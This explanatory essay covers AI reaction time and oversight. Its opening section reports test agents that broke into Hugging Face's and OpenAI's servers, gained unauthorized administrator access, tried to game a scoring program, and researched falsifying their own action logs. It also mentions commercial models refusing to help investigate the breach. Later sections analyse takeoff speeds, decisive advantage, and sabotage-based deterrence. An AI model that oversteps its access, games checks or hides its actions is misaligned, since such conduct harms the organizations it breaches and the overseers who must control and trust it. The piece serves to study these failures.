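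METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how agents began leaving one another messages on 8 July in a system that supplied them with software. More than 50 joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

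Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any task, according to Redwood researcher Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got their answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed without attacking anyone.

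METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the agents' very long records, though they say these systems are often unreliable. They looked mostly at the week of the attack and did not try to confirm OpenAI's report, which is the source for most of the earlier dates.

### Warnings from May onwards

An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw some of this around the same time, but the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies.

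On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the system that supplied their software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced it to the test and found that agents were using the system as a message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop. It continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' activity took the whole system down. Staff discovered only then how much control the agents had. They took the system offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

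The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July. They gained administrator access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running a command there. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach, who analysed the incident on his website. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

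On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own servers. Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. While investigating, they found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realized that the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face were the same one. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

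### Incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the live systems of real organizations. The earliest of the first three was in April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

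| What the agents did | Began | Developer noticed | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages and reached the internet (OpenAI) | 12 May | About 26 May, but understood it only in July | August |
| Took control of the system supplying their software (OpenAI) | 26 June | 27 June, but stopped it only on 5 July | August |
| Broke into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July; Hugging Face had cut them off on 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |
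| Broke into OpenAI's own servers (OpenAI) | 19 July | 19 July | August |
| Broke into three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | After 21 July | 30 July |

There were probably many more incidents. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of others involving misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes OpenAI agents posting over 18,000 messages on a German programming site. According to the summary, the European Union is investigating and OpenAI has acknowledged transparency failures.

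### How much of the delay came from speed

The speed of OpenAI's agents accounted for very little of the time the company lost. In June, its monitoring tool detected them within about a day, but the test ran for another week because staff had decided it could continue. In terms of the reaction-time condition, the slow step was deciding, as at Knight Capital in 2012.

OpenAI also seems to have been unclear about who should handle the problem. On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI admits that a week later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered. The company now says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is working out which teams must respond and who may stop a test.

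After the tests resumed, the agents had internet access for about 76 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff stopped the tests five and a half hours after an alert. A response that fast at the start of the 76 hours would have prevented the break-in, but no alert led anyone to the agents in time. The speed of the agents explains Anthropic's delay even less, because the company had held some of its records for about three months before it checked them and found the break-ins.

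Another cause of the wait between 13 and 20 July was that each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not connect them with the attack. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Fear of punishment deters an attacker only if the victim can find out whom to punish, and Hugging Face could not do that for a week.

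Speed mattered most inside Hugging Face, where the agents ran their first command on Saturday afternoon and controlled several groups of servers by early Sunday morning. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. A human attacker could also have exploited the weekend, though probably not as thoroughly.

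The number of agents may have mattered more than the speed of each one. Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's later report and gets 17,613 actions over five days, or about one every 25 seconds. A team of people could work at that pace for an afternoon, but would have more trouble keeping it up day and night while hundreds of its members tried different approaches. OpenAI reports that some of the agents' attempts failed, but with so many agents, each failure did little to set them back, and every attempt added to what defenders had to read.

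The number of messages does little to excuse OpenAI, though. Reading all 70,000 at ten seconds each would take one person nearly five working weeks, but anyone who read a few dozen would have seen that something was wrong.

The gap was also predictable. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran exercises in which participants had to respond to an AI system escaping control at a leading AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do.

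### What stopped the agents, and what they left behind

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without help from OpenAI. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to pick out suspicious events, alerted staff, who closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and cancelled the stolen credentials. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, when their test runs ended. METR does not know why so many runs ended at once.

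According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also used AI to work out what had happened, analysing more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards, meant to slow attackers, could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to an openly available model on its own computers. The refusals delayed its investigation, while the attacking agents were running without such safeguards.

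The damage was mostly reversible. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents changed a private code repository and proposed an alteration to the company's software that never went into use. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to be connected with the test, according to the timeline Schneier quotes. They also copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face can't undo the copying, so it has to trust OpenAI to deal with whatever the agents took.

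80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* likewise says the incidents disclosed so far have not caused significant damage, but warns against counting on this in future. The clean-up depended heavily on OpenAI, which wanted its agents stopped, preserved the evidence and shut down the model mainly responsible. In a separate statement, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Someone who used one of those models for a deliberate attack would have no reason to help with the clean-up.

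### Automated monitoring

OpenAI's main answer to the problem is to have AI monitor its agents. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can check both the reasoning and the actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI already monitored some of its internal work this way, mostly programming. It is now extending the monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and eventually aims to cover every model that can use tools.

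OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

The rule about pausing may help more than the extra monitoring. In June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, it would stop unless someone could show that it was safe. This is closer to the two-person rule for launch crews, which treats inaction as refusal.

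OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company was judging its own system after it knew what had happened. The claim also covers only the alert. In June staff received an alert and let the test continue, so much depends on whether they will follow the new rule, especially when pausing delays important work.

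If noticing takes half an hour and the rest of the response takes five and a half hours, as on 19 July, OpenAI needs six hours to stop its agents, which took 76 hours to reach Hugging Face. Agents would have to be more than about twelve times as fast to get there before OpenAI stopped them. This figure is rough, because the agents' progress also depended on when OpenAI started new batches of tests. Still, it suggests that speed was a small part of the problem in 2026 and could become a much larger one. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents needed less than 13 hours to gain broad control, and agents only a few times faster could have done so before anyone intervened.

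Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. They also want companies to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system. Regulators could then see whether checking was falling behind before an incident revealed it.

### Agents that hide what they do

Reading an agent's reasoning exposes unauthorized actions only if the reasoning is honest. OpenAI found that its models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring program. But the agents also did extensive research on how to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

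The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in 2025. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on the incident and summarized it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable ones. The panel thinks the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It calls this "not only a question of speed", because safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

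This is a serious objection to relying on faster monitoring. An agent that hides its first steps leaves others less time to respond, even if it acts no faster, just as a firm does when it conceals its plans. If the agent hides them well enough, a 30-minute alert never goes out. The panel does not claim that this is about to happen, and its page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might occur.

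The panel also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. This could save time. Anthropic's agents had been breaking into other organizations since April, but the company found out only after OpenAI had disclosed its own failure. If OpenAI had understood and reported what its engineers saw in May, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier.

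## An AI project that works many times faster than its rivals

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were only trying to pass a test. A more dangerous case would be a company or government laboratory whose AI systems do its research, so that it keeps getting faster while its competitors and regulators do not. People who worry about this usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress becomes much faster than under human researchers.

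No AI project has yet left its rivals behind in this way. The argument that one will is based on models and comparisons with earlier technologies, and one of its defenders has withdrawn an important part of his case.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from a machine about as capable as one person to a machine far more capable than all of humanity. He calls this transition the takeoff.

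A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which is long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people would have time to respond but not to build new institutions. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. In that case, Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand.

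He admits that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened. The Industrial Revolution took decades at the very least. He still thinks a slow takeoff improbable, because of a feedback loop that he describes with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of improving the system further

People do all the design work at first. Later the system contributes to its own design, and at some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than everyone else. In Bostrom's example, people working at a steady rate have been doubling a system's capability every 18 months, with each gain making the next one easier. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months. The next two take about 4.7 and 2.7 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 18 months of the crossover.

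This result depends heavily on how difficult further improvement is. If the difficulty stayed constant, the doublings would come at regular intervals, and if it rose quickly enough, the growth would fade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give an example of fading growth in which the first AI researchers might build successors that perform twice as well, the second generation might manage only a 50 per cent improvement, and so on. But in the past, doubling the research effort on software seems to have usually more than doubled performance or efficiency. On that basis, they think there is a roughly even chance that AI systems improving their own software would make progress accelerate. That claim is much weaker than Bostrom's, though the chance is still high.

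### What a lead of a few months is worth

The speed of a takeoff matters most when combined with the size of the gap between competitors. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb and 60 months behind with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, but only four months behind with intercontinental missiles and one month behind in putting a person into space. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical.

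If a takeoff lasted a few days, the leader would finish before a rival one month behind had started its own. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the result depends on when most of the progress comes. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader has a six-month head start. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. It therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, although their takeoffs overlap for six months.

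A simpler example has no feedback loop. Suppose a follower is 4 months behind when the leader becomes ten times faster. The follower takes 4 months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at its old pace. The follower then gets the same speed-up and stops falling further behind. It is still 4 months behind on the calendar, but those 4 months now represent 40 months of progress at the old pace.

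In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead of this kind might be enough for world domination even without an explosion. He started from a slower scenario, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that over the past three centuries, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. In the faster scenario, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would get far enough ahead at 30 per cent or more.

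By this standard, the follower in the example would be safe at a tenfold speed-up, since 40 months is far less than 30 years. At a hundredfold speed-up, it would be 400 months, or about 33 years, behind.

Critics reply that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo disagrees, because a project can use everything others publish as well as its own secret discoveries, so it can stay ahead while making only a small share of all discoveries. He also expects secrets to leak at roughly the present rate, since people would still be doing the leaking, and a secret that lasts a year would be worth much more when progress is fast. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but keeping secrets within a whole economy is much harder than keeping them within one company.

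In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that this argument contained a serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Published research is like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90 per cent of their acceleration, the distance hardly grows and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

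In the example with the 4-month lead, if only the leader accelerates, the follower ends up behind by 40 months of work at the old pace. But if public discoveries make both projects ten times faster on the same day, the follower can cover the leader's 4 months of secret work in about 12 days.

Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for anyone to pull away. But he still thinks one actor is more likely to get a decisive lead this time than in the past, because spying and leaks would probably not speed up as much as research. He guesses that a single company would probably get such a lead if it were doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Outsiders could at least try to estimate a company's share of research.

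Paul Christiano, the researcher whose slower scenario Kokotajlo borrowed, had made a different objection in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He argued that a team with a budget of a billion dollars could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For example, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 per cent because its research capacity had become more valuable than everything else. But if others saw such a change coming, they would buy, copy or seize the same capacity first.

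Followers also benefit from falling prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the cost of running a model as good as the one behind ChatGPT in late 2022 had fallen about 500-fold by early 2025. A regulator or a smaller company can therefore afford last year's best systems fairly soon. But a project working ten times faster makes a year's progress at the old pace in about five weeks, so last year's systems would be a poor substitute for the leader's.

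### The Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours

Governments, like the follower, would have to keep up with changes they had not made. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People land on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

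This matters because people would not think or talk ten times faster to keep up with the technology, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest picturing the century with technology advancing as it really did, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, thought that if the administration had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A president with 20 minutes might still have acted in time, but he would have had less chance to reject a bad first idea.

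MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is more likely than not to bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They calculate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their cautious projection is that research effort will grow ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI systems match human researchers. Their conclusion would still hold if that projection were a thousand times too high.

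That margin is comfortable only if enough extra thinking can make up for having to wait for experiments, and in some fields it may not. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many researchers work on it.

### How much of the work is thinking

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) discusses the same limit in computing. Some calculations can be split among many processors, but others contain steps that must be done in order, and adding processors cannot make the job finish sooner than its longest sequence of steps allows. This is the basis of Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a whole task when only part of it is made faster.

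The same rule applies to a bid for power. Let *T* be the reaction window at today's speed, and let *p* be the share of that time during which the project is waiting for somebody to think. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, then:

new window = T × (1 − p + p/k)

Suppose again that the window is 24 months and that the checks need 14.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Window if thinking is 10 times faster (months) | Window if thinking is 100 times faster (months) | Speed-up at which the checks fail |
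|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 17.5 | 16.9 | None |
| 50 per cent | 13.2 | 12.1 | 6 times |
| 70 per cent | 8.9 | 7.4 | 2.5 times |
| 90 per cent | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 times |

If thinking makes up less than about 42 per cent of the work, the project can't outrun the checks however fast it thinks, because the rest of the work takes at least 14 months. Above that share, a fairly small speed-up is enough. The kind of work the project has to do matters much more than whether it is ten or a hundred times faster.

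MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why such bottlenecks may not hold AI back. Simulations can replace some experiments. Researchers with almost unlimited time to think can design much better experiments and run many of them at once. Overall progress also depends on the average field, so it can be fast if mathematics and computer science advance quickly, even if medicine barely improves.

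The first two replies also apply to a bid for power, since they imply that a clever project could raise its own *p*. The third applies only partly. A project that needs a new weapon has to finish it, and fast progress in mathematics will not make up for a missing factory. But the project can choose its route, and it will presumably prefer one with little waiting.

### Routes with little waiting

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks what materials each route to domination requires and how long someone would need to control the AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory. Cyberweapons require only a computer, so a rogue employee might get further with them in a few hours than with anything that has to be physically built.

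Breaking into computers requires little besides thinking, at least until the attacker wants something physical to happen. Keeping control of them is harder because the owner can disconnect them.

Improving AI software is mostly thinking, but it also requires experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human researchers often wait days for the result of an experiment. Every experiment also uses chips that somebody had to manufacture. A faster project would therefore soon be waiting for its computers instead of its staff. It could choose its experiments more carefully, but it would still need to run some.

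Persuasion and deal-making are harder to classify. An AI system could write a million tailored messages in a morning, but readers would still take time to change their minds, and elections are held on fixed dates. Several writers still take this route seriously. Kokotajlo, for example, imagines a company taking over by capturing the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting a war against it. Such a campaign might not be very fast, but it could look like ordinary politics until near the end.

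Factories and armies take the longest to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build more robots, with industrial output doubling every few years or even every few months. But people would have to build the first generation, so this growth would start fairly gradually. It would also be easy to see, because a company that wanted its own robot army would have to buy large amounts of land, metal and electricity.

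A fast project might combine these routes, starting with the quick ones to gain time for the slow ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an early leader could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before anyone else saw their value, file enormous numbers of patents, or influence regulation in its favour. Each step might be legal, and each would make it harder for rivals to catch up.

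### If the checks use AI too

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that today's checks and balances "have evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds". She doubts they will automatically keep working at AI speeds. Courts, elections and newspapers might continue to exist while a small group with a vast AI workforce acted before any of them could respond.

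The strongest reply is that courts, legislatures and newspapers can use AI too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides control into sensing, deciding and intervening, which correspond closely to the three parts of reaction time. AI would help with all three, but much more with some than with others.

Noticing what a faster project is doing is largely a matter of reading, which AI does quickly and cheaply. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested in a 2007 talk, which a commenter on Grace's post transcribed, that people would be too slow to monitor AI systems but that other AI systems could do it. Companies such as Hugging Face and OpenAI already use AI to monitor AI systems to some extent.

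But a monitor can read only what it has access to. Hadshar expects outsiders to know little about the most advanced systems, the deals between companies and governments, or who is using how much computing power, unless someone makes the owners disclose it. Bostrom adds that a project run by AI systems would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or recruit. He also thought in 2014 that AI research would be hard to monitor because it required only a personal computer. That argument is weaker now. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power behind notable training runs had been growing by about 4.5 times a year since 2010, and a project that needs a huge data centre is much easier to find than one that needs only a laptop.

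People may also come to depend on AI to pick out what deserves their attention. Hadshar thinks events will move so quickly that journalists and judges will have no choice but to rely on it. If the fast project also supplies the system they use, it can influence what they notice.

**Deciding** would speed up less, because many of the obstacles don't come from slow thinking. An AI adviser could summarize the evidence in a minute and set out the likely results of each option. But officials would still have to understand the advice, trust it and agree with one another, and the law might require a hearing. Hadshar lists other reasons they might do nothing. A war or mass unemployment could take up their attention, and those who might have resisted could be growing rich from AI themselves.

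AI might also help a coalition by holding its members to a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could bind their automated forces to one in a way each could verify, or have an AI system enforce it. The Indian rulers of 1780 had no such tools. But a binding treaty helps only those who have already agreed to it, and they would have to finish negotiating before the project finished its work.

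A better way to save time is to decide on the response beforehand, as stock exchanges do when they set price limits that trigger trading halts. A legislature could specify what a company must do if, for example, its AI systems pass a certain test, although a good test would be much harder to choose than a price limit.

The time needed to **act** varies most. Sandberg observes that the physical world is slow compared with a fast computer, because machines take time to move, and large ones take longer than small ones. But a check can be extremely quick if the machinery is already in place. Japan's earthquake warning system detects the first tremors and stops trains before the main shock reaches them. A regulator could cut off a data centre in minutes if it had the legal power and a switch. Without them, it would need a court order and perhaps the police. A rival country would need even longer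 to build up its own forces, or it might try to sabotage the project.

The table below applies this to the checks in the 14-month example. The shares of thinking are invented, like the other figures.

| Step | Months today | Share that is thinking | Months if thinking is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | 90 per cent | 0.8 |
| Decide | 4 | 50 per cent | 2.2 |
| Act | 6 | 20 per cent | 4.9 |
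| Total | 14 | 49 per cent | 7.9 |

If both sides had equally good AI, the checks would succeed with more than five months to spare against a project whose work is half thinking, but would be over three months late against one whose work is 90 per cent thinking. With these figures, equal access to AI protects the checks only if thinking makes up less than about three quarters of the project's work. Sharing the technology is therefore not enough by itself, because the side with more hearings, votes and physical work gains less from it.

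Preparation would help the checks more than speeding up their thinking further. If they had decided in advance and could act within a month, they would need only 1.8 months in total, and would be in time even against the project whose work is 90 per cent thinking. Even thinking infinitely fast, they would need 7.2 months with their present procedures.

Assuming equal access is also optimistic, because the project would have its newest systems before anyone else. If those who check the project could do their thinking only three times faster, they would need about 9.5 months to react. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not just the executive branch, to have the most advanced AI. She also wants computing power spread more widely, and she is wary of plans to put all AI development into one institution, even an international one. She would prefer an international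 body to hire several competing developers, so that no project is the only one working at full speed.

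## Sabotage and agreed pacing: two proposals to keep rivals in time

Hearings, votes and construction would slow courts, legislatures and rival states even if their AI were as good as a fast project's. They might still keep up if the project slowed down. Rival governments could threaten to sabotage any project that came close to giving its owner control over everyone else, or developers and governments could agree to limit the pace of development.

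### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the sabotage proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the stand-off in which any nuclear power that attacks another can expect to be destroyed too. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

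Suppose the United States started a project to build superintelligence. China would be in danger, like everyone else, if the United States lost control of the result, and could be dominated if it kept control. Either way, China would have a reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. If both governments understood this, neither would expect such a project to survive, and they might not start one.

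Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to open conflict:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
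| Covert sabotage | Stealing models, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Missile strikes on a data centre or its power station |
| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, or threats to targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often turn out unpredictably even without interference, so developers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Defence would be much harder than sabotage. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage the construction during that time.

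Nuclear retaliation can come late because submarines survive the attack. A state that waited until its rival had superintelligence might have nothing left to retaliate with, so MAIM is a preventive check. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It has to meet the reaction-time condition, with the "notice" step split in two:

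detect + recognize + decide + strike < time until nobody can stop the project

The attack must also delay the project long enough to change the outcome. MAIM is less demanding than retaliation in one respect, because sabotage can work even if the victim never finds out who did it.

### From detection to delay

A large AI project is hard to hide completely. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the size and heat of its data centres, and to lax security at most AI companies. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who count chips and buildings may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for far less than American companies were spending, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Spies could also mistake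 harmless activity for a threat, for instance if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

A government that has found a project must also recognize it as a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously calls for an attack. One of MAIM's three proposers replied beneath the essay that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a usable red line. He wrote that such a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

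This answer works best if a company switches to automated research all at once. A company that hands over a little more of its research each month might cross the line without anyone agreeing on when it happened. Recognition can also be slow even for people with far better information than a spy would have. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took about two months to understand its own agents in 2026.

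If a recursion took three months, a delay of that length would leave one month to decide and strike. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if waiting for a recursion turned out to be too late. An earlier line would give states more time, but it would be harder to agree on because it would also forbid a larger share of ordinary research.

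Deciding to attack would be hard, because governments treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line, since American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested which attacks would count. Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue against MAIM, because China may not dare to sabotage an American AI project if it believes the threat.

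Even a successful attack may not achieve much. The victim can rebuild the data centre or move training elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, and its researchers will still know what they learned. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, which would cause a longer delay.

A long delay could reverse the rivals' positions. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If a Chinese attack set the American project back a year, China would be six months ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to attack next. Stealing the leading model would be less disruptive, because it would narrow the gap without reversing it. The MAIM proposer who replied to them counts theft as a form of sabotage for this reason.

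If a government buried its data centres to escape MAIM, rivals would probably see the construction and have years to respond. But they might not notice forbidden research in an ordinary data centre until it was too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They suggest that an AI system could eventually examine a data centre's code and report only whether the code broke the rules, without revealing any secrets.

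### The pressure to strike early

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by the research organization RAND. One of their arguments, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is lost to sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope the project survives.

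This can be put in numbers. Let *V* be the value of completing the project, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *c* any extra cost to the victim beyond losing the project. If giving up is worth zero, carrying on is worth (1 − s) × V − s × c, so the threat deters only if:

s ≥ V / (V + c)

If the prize is worth ten times the extra cost, sabotage must have at least a 91 per cent chance of success. Rivals could lower this to 50 per cent by threatening enough other targets to make the extra cost as large as the prize, but that would make a wider war more likely.

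Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. The government would have to spend money and time on defences, and it would reveal its intentions by rejecting inspections. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a project, though deterrence was supposed to make sabotage unnecessary.

Arnold worries that each side will expect an attack once the other thinks it is close to superintelligence, and will therefore attack first. Russia and Germany had a similar incentive in July 1914. The danger is greatest when the evidence is poor and time is short. Suppose a government believes that domination by its rival would be twenty times as bad as a mistaken attack. If it can't wait for better evidence, it does best to attack whenever the chance of a real bid for dominance is above one in 21, or about 5 per cent. Around that threshold,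 about nineteen in twenty attacks would be mistakes. If the rival's project would still be vulnerable a month later, the government could wait for better evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival might judge a limited attack on data centres safer than letting the project finish. In the early 1960s the United States seriously discussed a similar attack to cripple China's nuclear programme, but never carried it out. That restraint makes early strikes seem slightly less likely, but it also suggests that a government planning an AI project might not take the threat of sabotage seriously.

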